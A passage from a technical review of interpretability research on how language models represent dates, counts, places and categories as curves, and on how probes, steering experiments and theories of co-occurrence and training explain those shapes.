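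With a finite sample, f needs a definite form. Modell writes it as β·h(z), where h(z) lists the values of cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of cubic pieces. For 70 years of release dates there are 280 joints between pieces, enough to fit noise. Modell therefore adds a penalty on the integral of f″(z)², which is large for wiggly functions, and another on the squared length of w. For any given β, ridge regression gives the best w. Substituting that w leaves a quadratic expression in β alone, and minimising it at a fixed variance gives a generalised eigenvalue problem:

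Mβ = νΣβ.

Here βᵀMβ is the prediction error plus the penalties, and βᵀΣβ is the variance of f. The eigenvector with the smallest ν gives the smooth function that the activations predict best, and the next eigenvectors give the remaining functions. Without the penalties, this is canonical correlation analysis between the splines and the activations.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the United States. Modell fitted the probe on half of each set and tested it on the other half. The model read each name, such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", and the probe used the activation at the name's last token. The most predictable function of time was almost exactly the year itself. For places, the activations predicted latitude and longitude less well than the most predictable function of location.

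The functions are fixed only up to a rotation, as in factor analysis, so Modell rotated them to make each one close to zero over most of its range. After this rotation, the five leading functions of time at layer 16 roughly separated the decades, and many of the 32 leading functions of place each singled out one state. The separation of decades is far from sharp, since the activations explained only 34 to 44% of the variance of each rotated function on unseen works.

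The independence assumption could also fail here. For example, place names in Louisiana are more often French than those in Ohio. If the model encodes a name's language, the average activation for Louisiana includes some of the "French" component, which the probe would include in the map.

### Steering release dates

To test whether the model uses the curve for time, Modell took 1,400 works from the test set, 200 from each decade, and asked the model for their release dates. Modell added αφ(z), with α = 100, to the activation at the last token of the title, one layer at a time, for every target year z from 1950 to about 2019. Modell measured effectiveness by the probability the model gave to years within two years of the target. Effectiveness peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and fell sharply after layer 15. From layer 20 on, steering was no better than not steering.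 Except for targets in the 1950s, the model still completed the sentence with a year about as often as it did without steering.

The date remained just as readable in the later layers, where steering no longer worked. By then, attention has presumably copied it to later positions, so changing it at the title comes too late. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. Probes could read a property throughout layers 0 to 15, but intervening had the largest effect at layer 5.

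The multiplier of 100 also needs explaining, because φ(z) is already as large as the date's natural contribution if the estimated curve has the size given by the formulas above. The intervention would then push a hundred times as far as that contribution does. The experiment shows that these directions can control the date the model gives, but it is weaker evidence that the ordinary differences between dates control it.

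### Comparing rival shapes

The Manifold Probe lets the data determine the shape. Tiblias and colleagues start from a list of candidate shapes and ask which fits best, a method they call supervised multi-dimensional scaling. Each shape corresponds to a rule for the distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ) between two labels. If dates run from 0 to 1 over the year, a straight line puts 31 December and 1 January almost a full unit apart. A circle puts them almost together, because its rule is

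d = 2 sin(πδ),

where δ is the shorter way round between the dates. The method then looks for a matrix W that maps activations to three dimensions so that the distances between mapped points match these target distances, by minimising

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)².

The score, called stress, measures the remaining mismatch on activations not used in the fitting. Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and separate clusters at equal distances.

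Tiblias and colleagues wrote prompts that described three people's actions, with a date, time or duration for each, and then asked a question such as who acted first. Dates usually fitted a circle best, but when the question was who was born in spring, the same dates formed clusters by the end of the prompt. Durations fitted a logarithmic line, though the researchers note that they chose logarithmically spaced durations. In a separate test on cities, a sphere fitted better than the flat and cylindrical alternatives. The best-fitting shape for each task was mostly the same across model families and across Llama models from 3 to 70 billion parameters. The fit was much worse when the labels were randomly shuffled.

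The scores of rival shapes were often close, so Tiblias and colleagues used 500 bootstrap samples to choose between them. Researchers can draw as many bootstrap samples as they like, so a statistically significant difference between two shapes may still be small. The full representation may also differ from a shape that fits well, because W may discard dimensions. For example, the four-dimensional loop for the year in the previous section would get a perfect score as a circle, since its first two coordinates trace one. Like a probe, the method tests whether a shape is linearly available in the activations.

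To test whether the model needs these subspaces, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to them in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B, at the last token of the date or time. Accuracy fell as the noise increased, even when it affected only two dimensions. The same noise had no detectable effect in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions, so the model's answers depend on information in the subspaces the method found. The experiment does not support any particular shape, though, because noise would do the same damage if the dates lay on a line or in no order at all.

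### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

The most complete account of a model computing with curves is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025. It explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where each line of a text ends. Language models have to make this prediction because much of their training text has lines of limited width.

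In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters long and the current one ends with "also called", 42 characters in. The next word should be "aluminum", which would take the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. A shorter word such as "tin" would fit. The model receives only token numbers, which don't show how long the words are. It therefore has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines and compare the space left with the length of a word it has not yet written.

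Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. The model therefore doesn't store the count along one direction, even though a linear probe after layer 1 predicted it with an R² of 0.985. Ten directions from a sparse dictionary, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, lie along the curve. Each responds to a range of counts, and the ranges widen as the counts grow.

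The curve also ripples. The cosine between the vectors for two counts is high when the counts are close, negative when they are somewhat further apart, and positive again when they are further apart still. Ideally, perhaps, each vector would be similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. That is easy in 150 dimensions, but the closest approximation in a handful of dimensions has ripples. If the counts lay on a straight line instead, spacing them widely enough to distinguish them reliably would make some of the vectors very long.

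Gurnee and colleagues ran two interventions to test whether the model uses this curve. In the first, removing the six-dimensional subspace from one early layer made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, and hardly affected other tokens. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension had little effect. In the second, they took the "aluminum" example, subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three adjacent early layers. The model's prediction changed as if the line were longer or shorter, and changing the activations only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to produce this effect. These changes are the same size as natural differences between counts, so they give much more convincing evidence than a large steering vector would.

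### Comparing two curves

The tokens that mark earlier line breaks carry a second curve, for the width of the line. An attention head compares the two. In simplified form, suppose that the current count is an angle a on a circle and the line width an angle b on another. The head turns one circle by a small angle ε, and its attention score is then

q·k = cos(b − a − ε),

which is highest when the count is just short of the width. So the head attends strongly to the previous line break when the end of the line is near, whatever the width. With a single number for each quantity, the score could only be a multiple of their product (plus terms in each one alone), and it would have no peak where the two are nearly equal.

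In Haiku, the cosine between the count and width vectors is initially at most about 0.25, and it is highest when the two numbers are equal. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the highest cosine is close to 1 and occurs where the count is slightly smaller than the width. Another randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern. By Yao and colleagues' argument, described in an earlier section, the exact cosine between a query and a key depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, but the attention scores do not.

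One such head gives nearly the same output for 5 remaining characters as for 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the relevant distances. Removing the two-dimensional subspace that contains this sum again affected mainly line breaks. Replacing the sum with its average for a different number of remaining characters changed the prediction for "aluminum".

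In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranked a place with a line break above one without in 91% of pairs.

Many heads also share the counting. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers predict it with an R² of 0.97. Roughly speaking, each first-layer head estimates the number of tokens since the last line break, multiplies it by the average token length of about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together.

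The explanation also predicts a mistake. Some of the heads that look for the previous line break also respond to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted a line break. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly from code, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. Because this test changes only the input, the model produces every activation itself. Together with the substitutions, the test is good evidence that the model normally uses the curves.

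Gurnee and colleagues left several parts of the computation unexplained, including how the model combines the widths of earlier lines and how it handles words of more than one token. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the interventions on Haiku because its weights are private.

### Steering along a curve

If activations lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them passes through points that the model may never produce. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested what happens at such points. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched that distribution. They call what the model has inferred about the mean and standard deviation its belief. As the mean went from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the average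 activations traced a curve.

They then tried to move the mean of the model's prediction from 300 to 500. As a baseline, they steered along the straight line towards the average activation for a mean of 700. This moved the mean but also made the predicted distribution much wider. Steering along a spline through the average activations for intermediate means kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. They report these effects in plots, without a summary number.

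The softmax alone does not explain the widening. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of y is −(y − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant. Averaging this for means of 300 and 700 gives −(y − 500)²/2σ² plus a constant, so the prediction halfway between two context vectors should have a mean of 500 and an unchanged standard deviation of 100. (Averaging the probabilities themselves would give a standard deviation of 224.) The final rescaling can't be the cause either, because it lengthens the midpoint, which is shorter than the two ends, and this sharpens the prediction. The widening more likely comes from the model giving very distant numbers more probability than a normal distribution would. Steering along the curve avoids the problem because the curve passes through averages of real activations, whose predictions have the right spread.

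Sarfati and colleagues also steered with a family of probes, one for each mean, and moved smoothly from one probe's direction to the next. This kept the spread steady only for means between about 300 and 500. In another test, they tried to predict the activations for other combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding the curve for one to the curve for the other, but the predictions were inaccurate. This is a problem for the Manifold Probe, which assumes that each property contributes a separate term to a sum.

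In May 2026 a researcher outside Goodfire, where the study originated, reproduced its main results, including the widening on the straight path and the steadier spread on the curve. However, interpolating between probes worked less well than the paper reported, even with the published code. The paper had also found that the probes spanned fewer dimensions in the last layer than in the layers just before it, but this drop disappeared with a different training method.

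*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, also from Goodfire and several universities, extended the comparison to more tasks. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?". The researchers averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer, reduced them to 64 dimensions and drew a spline through the averages. They then replaced the activation with 50 successive points from one answer to another, along either the spline or a straight line.

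To measure how natural the resulting outputs were, the researchers fitted a second curve, the output curve, through the model's average output probabilities for each answer. They defined the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q as −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when they agree. The table gives the cumulative distance from the output curve (lower is better). The last two columns give results from the reverse test, in which the researchers chose a path along the output curve, searched for activations that would produce it, and measured how closely these followed the activation curve (R², higher is better).

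| Task | Distance, straight path | Distance, curved path | R² of straight path | R² of path found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Curved paths stayed about 2.8 times closer to natural outputs than straight paths did. Going from Monday to Thursday, curved paths moved probability through Tuesday and Wednesday. Straight paths tended to jump between answers that are not neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any answer.

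This comparison favours the curve, though, because the spline passes exactly through the average activation for every answer along the way, so its outputs should be close to natural at those points. The straight path passes through these averages only at its two ends. A harder baseline would join the same averages with short straight segments, which would show whether the smooth curve matters or only the averages it passes through. For days of the week, the averages may well be what matters, given the evidence in the previous section that the week is seven separate points. The search in the opposite direction is more informative, because many different activations could produce the same outputs. However, it was confined to the 32 dimensions in which the activations vary most, and for ages it recovered the curve only loosely.

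Another experiment used a geometry that the model could not have learned in training. The researchers placed unrelated words on a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model the sequence of words visited on a long walk between neighbouring squares. Its activations came to form a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the prediction along a row or column with little change in the other coordinate, whereas steering along a straight path again made the prediction jump.

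They also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car climbing out of a valley. Along the curved path between two positions, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly up the hill, while along the straight path it blurred and then jumped. These frames are better evidence than the experiment's correlations, even though the correlations look stronger than the earlier ones. Distances on the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between outputs, against 0.06 for straight-line distances, but the researchers computed the "output" probabilities from the distances between activations, so much of the agreement is built in.

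Steering along a curve has no advantage where the curve is nearly straight. *PersonaManifold* (2026) steers models between personas and finds that the curved and straight paths almost coincide for many pairs of personas. The ratio of the distance along the manifold to the straight-line distance indicates when following the curve will help.

### Labels, concepts and models

Nearly all of these methods need someone to supply the concept and its values. Modell estimates that, for a leading model, the probe may need tens of thousands of labelled examples or a preliminary reduction of dimensions. Fitting a spline also requires knowing how the values are ordered, for example that Tuesday comes after Monday and that the week is a loop. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removes part of this requirement by learning paths without labelled averages or a prescribed order.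 On four arithmetic tasks, its method reliably reached the target answer, but its paths were more natural than the baselines' only when there were few possible answers.

A researcher can also choose the wrong concept. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first, when they used only probes and interventions, because they trained probes for mixtures of quantities that the model represents separately. They recognised the character count and the line width only after finding directions for both with the sparse dictionary, which needs no labels.

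A subtler error is to credit a concept with a shape that belongs to another. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) checked for this in GPT-J, Llama and Pythia as they did arithmetic, testing whether a quantity was readable, whether it had a definite shape, whether the shape was its own and whether it affected the answer. Only 46 of 1,330 cases passed all four tests. One quantity in multiplication was readable, had a clear shape and on average passed the causal test in two of the three models, yet it inherited its shape from the product of the units digits, on which it depends. Interventions don't reveal the error, because inherited shapes passed the causal test about as often (42%) as shapes that were a quantity's own (41%).

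Dates, counts and weekdays are also unusually convenient to study, because their values are known and the answer is often a single token. For refusal or flattery, nobody knows what the values are or how far apart they should be, and the effect of steering would be spread over a whole reply. *Manifold Steering* lists both as open problems. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024, the language models in these steering and noise experiments are also small, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Tiblias and colleagues found the same shapes in a 70-billion-parameter model, but they tested only a 3-billion-parameter model to see whether it uses them.

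## Why text and training produce these shapes

A language model is trained only to give a high probability to the next word, yet it can learn to arrange the months in a circle, or to make the step from "king" to "queen" parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". One explanation of these shapes starts from this training objective and from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Another starts from the text, particularly how often words appear near one another.

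### Words that a context rules out

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified model of language built from yes/no concepts. Every combination of values has its own word. A text settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female. The probability of the next word depends only on the settled concepts. Concepts may influence one another, and a graph records which do so directly. Each word and each set of settled concepts has a vector that training can adjust freely, so there are no layers.

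Their first result needs a strong assumption. Suppose that every context that leaves gender open gives the same log-odds K for the female word against the male one, in every pair. By the softmax rule,

λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = K = λ(x)·(γ(woman) − γ(man)).

The difference between the two steps is then orthogonal to every such context vector, so the steps have the same component in the span of those vectors. The assumption holds if all concepts are independent, but in real text they are not. For example, the odds of a female word change after a sentence about nuns.

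The second result does without this assumption and relies on gradient descent. After "She is the", the word "king" should have almost no chance against "queen". The softmax can never make a probability exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Suppose that texts about women have the context vector (1, 1), that texts about men have (−1, 1), and that the step from a male word to its female partner is (v₁, v₂). Jiang and colleagues use an exponential error, which here is

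e^(−v₁−v₂) + e^(−v₁+v₂) = e^(−v₁) (e^(v₂) + e^(−v₂)).

Gradient descent makes v₁ grow without limit and shrinks v₂ to zero. If the step from "king" to "queen" starts at (0, 1) and the step from "man" to "woman" at (0, −2), both end up pointing along (1, 0). They become parallel because the same two context vectors contribute to the gradient updates for both. In general, the direction of each step converges to the one that separates the two contexts by the widest margin.

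When training also adjusts the context vectors, the difference between the female and male contexts ends up pointing in the same direction as the steps between words. This alignment requires all the vectors to start out perpendicular to one another and equally long, which is nearly true of random vectors in a high-dimensional space. The alignment may be the side effect of training that Park and colleagues suspected when the ordinary inner product worked better than expected in Llama 2.

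The theorem covers only a small part of training, in which contexts settle one concept and leave all others open. With more concepts, the variety of contexts matters. In an example with three concepts, training on too few kinds of context gave the second concept two different directions, depending on the value of the first.

Jiang and colleagues tested the whole problem by simulating random graphs of three to seven concepts, with as many dimensions as concepts. Steps for the same concept had an average cosine of at least 0.97, whether the comparison was between two word steps, two context steps, or one of each. Steps for different concepts were nearly perpendicular even when the concepts influenced each other, which is another reason not to infer independence from a right angle.

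They also compared translated sentences in Llama 2. The average change in the context vector from French to Spanish aligned better with the word directions for related language pairs than with those for unrelated concepts. The cosines were well below those in the simulations.

### Twelve months from a table of counts

The second explanation concerns networks that learn one fixed vector per word, such as those behind the analogy results of 2013. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from two sets of numbers. Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j appear near each other, as a share of all pairs, and Pᵢ is how often word i appears. They combine these into an association score:

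Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

The score is 0 if two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 0.67 if they do so twice as often. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that training such a network approximately produces word vectors whose inner products match M as closely as the number of dimensions allows. These vectors come from the eigenvectors of M. If φ is a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, one coordinate of word i is √λ times φ's entry for that word. The words spread most along the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

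Suppose the score for two months depends only on the gap g between them around the year, so that January and February have the same score C(1) as November and December. Take the list whose entry for month j is cos(2πkj/12), where k is a whole number. Multiplying it by M gives, for month i,

Σ C(g) cos(2πk(i + g)/12) = cos(2πki/12) × Σ C(g) cos(2πkg/12),

where the sum runs over all twelve gaps. The sine terms have dropped out because a gap forwards has the same score as an equal gap backwards. The result is the original list times a number, so the cosine list is an eigenvector, and the same calculation works for the sine list with the same eigenvalue. Together they give month j coordinates proportional to (cos(2πkj/12), sin(2πkj/12)), which is a point on a circle.

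For k = 1, the months go around the circle once, 30 degrees apart. For k = 2, they go around twice, and so on. Suppose, for example, that the score is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of distance.

| Turns per year (k) | Angle between neighbouring months | Eigenvalue | Share of the spread among months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 1.98 | 44% |
| 2 | 60° | 0.98 | 22% |
| 3 | 90° | 0.61 | 13% |
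| 4 | 120° | 0.42 | 9% |
| 5 | 150° | 0.36 | 8% |

The remaining 4% lies along a single direction, where the coordinate alternates from month to month. A plot of the two leading coordinates shows a circle, and the smaller circles add ripples in further dimensions. The first three coordinates form a loop that rises and falls twice a year, like the edge of a saddle.

Real counts come quite close to this pattern. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) counted months in 17 million words of Wikipedia, separating the month "May" from the verb. The gap alone accounted for 87% of the variation in the scores. The predicted positions in the first two circles had an average cosine of 0.96 with the learned ones, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels.

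### Years, maps, chords and stars

Years don't wrap around, so the first and last have a low score. Suppose we have five consecutive years, and the score for a pair again halves with each year of separation. Once we subtract the average vector, the two leading coordinates of the years are (−0.62, 0.43), (−0.48, −0.15), (0, −0.56), (0.48, −0.15) and (0.62, 0.43), which form a U. The first coordinate separates early years from late ones, and the second separates both ends from the middle. Longer sequences add faster waves, whose frequencies are no longer whole numbers, and produce a bent curve whose ends don't meet.

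This also explains why linear probes can read a date from a curve. A sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced values on a loop, the probe's error shrinks as it uses more waves.

They compared these predictions with word vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B. In both, the months lay on a loop and the years from 1700 to 2020 on an open, rippled curve. The main map-like patterns for 48 American states also agreed with a model in which the score depends only on distance.

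Learned representations depart from the theory in several ways. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which an unusual number of articles discuss. Gemma processes years digit by digit, so 1735 and 1835 get similar activations for reasons unrelated to history. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes. Its simplest version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

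Storan and colleagues extend the proof to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, transposing both chords or exchanging major and minor by inversion leaves the scores for pairs of major and minor chords roughly the same. The positions predicted from this symmetry had an average cosine of 0.98 with the learned positions. The average was 0.91 for ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chords, but the researchers computed that prediction from the network's own activations instead of from chord counts. The ChordBERT result therefore shows that the network has the same symmetry, but not that the counts caused it.

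They also reanalysed the star positions that Berdnikov and Liokumovich found in language models. On a sphere, groups of three, five and seven dimensions take the place of the circles, and these groups appeared in order in five of the seven models. Word vectors from four astronomy books, chosen because they guide readers around the sky, had an average cosine of 0.55 with the true positions.

### The circle without its own data

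If the circle came only from sentences that mention two months, it should disappear without them. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all such sentences. In the calculation, they set the score of every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. With 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the deleted scores. (They left out "May" because its other meanings distort its vector.)

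The order of the months can still be recovered from how often they appear with other words. December and January both appear often with "ski", while July and August appear often with "beach". Suppose there are N seasonal words whose scores all depend on the time of year. The eigenvalues for the yearly waves grow in proportion to N, but the test still changes only the 144 entries for pairs of months, so the leading eigenvectors hardly change when N is large. In a smaller test, adding ten strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover their order, but adding the numbers "one" to "seventeen" was not.

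This result requires vectors with fewer dimensions than there are words, so that training keeps the patterns many words share. With as many dimensions as words, the vectors could reproduce the zeros exactly and the circle would be lost. Correlated features share dimensions in a related way in the word-list experiment by Prieto and colleagues.

The same reasoning applies to analogies. Karkada and colleagues cite work by Korchinski and others, which derives from co-occurrence that the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". They also cite an earlier experiment in which analogies persisted after sentences containing both words of a pair were removed. Co-occurrence can therefore explain both the circles and the directions that Jiang and colleagues attribute to gradient descent.

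### Trees from the same counts

For categories, the relevant distance is the number of steps between two words in WordNet's hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* finds that in a hierarchy of organisms the average score falls by about 70% with each step. Take "flower" and "tree" under plants and "bird" and "fish" under animals, so that words in the same group are two steps apart and words in different groups are four. For simplicity, let a word's score with itself be 1 and let the score halve with each step. The score is then ¼ for two different words in the same group and 1/16 for words in different groups.

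The list (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates plants from animals, is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 + ¼ − 2/16 = 1.125. The lists (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), which separate flower from tree and bird from fish, have eigenvalue 1 − ¼ = 0.75. The broad division therefore accounts for more of the spread than either finer one. The paper proves that this coarse-to-fine order holds in any complete binary tree if the scores are positive and decrease with distance.

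Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on many 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. The leading directions matched it better than shuffled labels did, both for word vectors built from counts and for Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. Vectors constructed from the fitted decay alone also had nearly perpendicular steps from parent to child, so the right angles discussed in an earlier section need no special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart also conclude that the organisation may be useful but that usefulness does not drive it. Their experiments support the first claim better than the second, because even if counts can produce a pattern, training might still strengthen it because the model uses it.

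The test excluded words with several meanings from the chosen vocabulary. The theory describes average scores, and individual pairs can deviate considerably from the average for pairs at the same distance.

### Why the words don't all end up equally far apart

In 2020 Papyan and colleagues found a much simpler geometry in image classifiers. If training continues after the classifier has learned every example, all activations for one class converge to a single point, an effect called neural collapse. When the classes are equally common, these points become the corners of a regular simplex. Every pair is then equally far apart, so a truck is as far from a car as from a dog. A language model is also a classifier, with one class per next word. If it collapsed in the same way, its context vectors would lose all meaning except the next word.

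Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, show how one theory can account for both outcomes. Their table has a row for each word and a column for each context, with a 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text and a 0 if it doesn't. They subtract each column's average. In a simplified model with at least as many dimensions as words, long training makes the word and context vectors approximate factors of this table. If every context has its own next word, the table before the subtraction is the identity matrix, no direction matters more than another, and the result is a regular simplex. If contexts share next words, some directions matter more. In their example with organisms, the most important direction separates plants from animals. They also show that, with squared error, training learns the most important directions first.

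But a long passage of text is almost always unique, so it has only one next word in the training data. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, reproduced this situation with small transformers. Each of 800 inputs consisted of an identification number, a shade of red or blue, and one of four shapes in one of several versions. The correct answer was one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Red circles and red squares had no label in common, so shared next words could not make their representations similar.

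After 30 passes through the data, the activations were nevertheless arranged by colour and shape. By 10,000 passes they had moved towards the simplex, especially in the larger networks. Two more complicated artificial languages gave similar results, although some of the structure remained at the end. Zhao and colleagues also prove, for a simpler network that adds up word vectors and rescales the sum, that the first step of gradient descent favours inputs with shared attributes, even though the simplex has the lowest error. In this experiment, meaning shapes the activations through similarities among the inputs and the course of training. However, language models usually see most of their text only once, and the researchers leave open what happens then.

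Trained language models are far from collapse. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) grouped activations near the end of 14 models by the word that actually came next. In 13 of the models, 79 to 91% of the variance was between contexts with the same next word. Full collapse would reduce that share to zero. Differences between ten broad word categories accounted for 4 to 12% of the variance.

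Abrahao argues that this variation has to exist. If the choice between two words depends on the context, the contexts must differ along the direction that separates the two words. Let q be the average probability of the first word, R the distance between the word vectors, and I the average information that a context gives about the choice. The variance D of the context vectors then satisfies

D ≥ 16q(1 − q)I / R².

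Suppose half the contexts give the first word a probability of 90% and the other half give it 10%, and the word vectors are 2 apart. Then q is ½, I is 0.37, and the bound is also 0.37. The actual variance must be at least 1.21, so the bound is correct but loose. For 286 pairs of words in four real models, the variance along the relevant direction was typically 21 times the minimum. The proof covers only categories of two words.

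The share of variance between categories also changes during training. In the Pythia models, it rose to 15–21% within the first thousand steps, fell to 5–7%, and then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes tested. The early rise and fall resemble what happened in the artificial experiment, but the recovery does not.

Abrahao also withdraws some earlier evidence for simplices, including Abrahao's own. If K vectors of equal length add up to zero, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(K − 1), the value for a regular simplex. Two vectors at (1, 0) and two at (−1, 0) have an average cosine of −⅓, the same as a regular tetrahedron, although they lie on a line. To detect a regular simplex, one has to check that the individual cosines are equal.

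The objective alone also does not explain circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) compares a circle with a simplex for networks that learn arithmetic on a clock face. With many classes, the circle's error is higher by log I₀(1/τ). Here τ controls how sharply scores turn into probabilities, and I₀(1/τ) is the average of e^(cos θ/τ) around the circle. With τ = 1, the difference is 0.24. But a circle needs only two dimensions, while a simplex needs nearly as many as there are classes. So networks presumably form circles because of regularities in the task, a shortage of dimensions or the course of training.

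### Whether the two explanations compete

The two theories mostly complement each other, because each relies on something the other supplies. The theory of Jiang and colleagues takes the concepts as given and does not explain why months should form a circle. The co-occurrence theory needs assumptions about training. When a network learns separate vectors for a word as target and as context, its coordinates are as free as those at the last layer of a language model, so the circle could be an ellipse. Karkada and colleagues rule this out by assuming a particular random initialization, much as Jiang and colleagues assume perpendicular vectors of equal length. Text determines which patterns are strong, and gradient descent helps determine the coordinates in which they appear.

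It is much less certain how far this carries over to transformers, because the proofs about co-occurrence cover fixed word vectors, not activations that change with the sentence. In Gemma, "May" appears in its proper place on the circle only if the prompt makes clear that it is a month, and the months become more circular from layer to layer. The pair counts do not explain how the layers produce these effects.

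*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measures how activations for about 1,000 words move when the prompt changes, for example from a neutral prompt to one about typical situations. No single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variance in these movements, yet the pattern of movements in one model helped to predict those in another. The paper also reports that the models' shared arrangement of concepts cannot be reduced to co-occurrence. This is evidence against explaining the arrangement by pairs of words alone, but richer statistics of text could still explain it, since all the models learned from text.

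Two cases from the previous section are even harder to explain with pair counts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve for the number of characters in a line represents a quantity that usually doesn't appear in the text, so no table of word pairs can contain it. Neighbours on the invented grid of words did appear together in the prompt, but the grid's layout could not have come from the training text, so the model must have computed it as it read the prompt.

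The explanations differ in the role they give frequencies. In the gradient-descent theorem, the final direction depends on which words a context rules out, and in the simulations parallel steps appeared even with randomly chosen probabilities. In the co-occurrence theory, the scores determine the geometry. One could test which is right by training the same transformer on a corpus and on a modified copy. The copy would repeat some passages more often than others, without dropping any, until the scores lost the regular pattern that makes "king" to "queen" parallel to "man" to "woman". Every context would still allow the same words. With the modified copy, the steps should no longer be parallel if co-occurrence is responsible, but should still become parallel as training continues if exclusion is responsible.

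Merullo and others found a link between frequent co-occurrence and linear relations, which is weak evidence for the frequency explanation. But a model also trains more on frequent pairs, which would help it learn linear relations under either explanation.

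## Which university departments do this work

University statisticians, physicists, engineers and computer scientists developed most of the theory described in the previous sections, while companies such as Anthropic and Goodfire produced much of the evidence about how models use curves. Most of the contributors from mathematics departments are statisticians.

The table below lists a selection of university groups. Their affiliations come from papers and official pages, and a row gives no department if the paper names only the university. The third column describes the mathematics in the listed paper, which may be only part of its authors' work.

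| Institution and department | People | Mathematics | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago, Department of Statistics and Data Science Institute | Victor Veitch, Kiho Park | Causal inference, latent variables | Park and colleagues on the causal inner product |
| Carnegie Mellon University, Machine Learning Department; University of Chicago, Booth School of Business | Goutham Rajendran, Pradeep Ravikumar; Bryon Aragam | Latent-variable models, gradient descent | Jiang and colleagues on the origins of linear representations |
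| Imperial College London, Department of Mathematics | Alexander Modell | Splines, penalised regression | Modell on the Manifold Probe |
| University of Edinburgh, School of Mathematics | Patrick Rubin-Delanchy | Metric geometry | Modell and colleagues on distances along curves |
| University of Bristol, School of Mathematics | Nick Whiteley | Metric geometry | The same paper |
| University of California, Santa Barbara, Electrical and Computer Engineering | Nina Miolane | Symmetry groups | Storan and colleagues on months, chords and stars |
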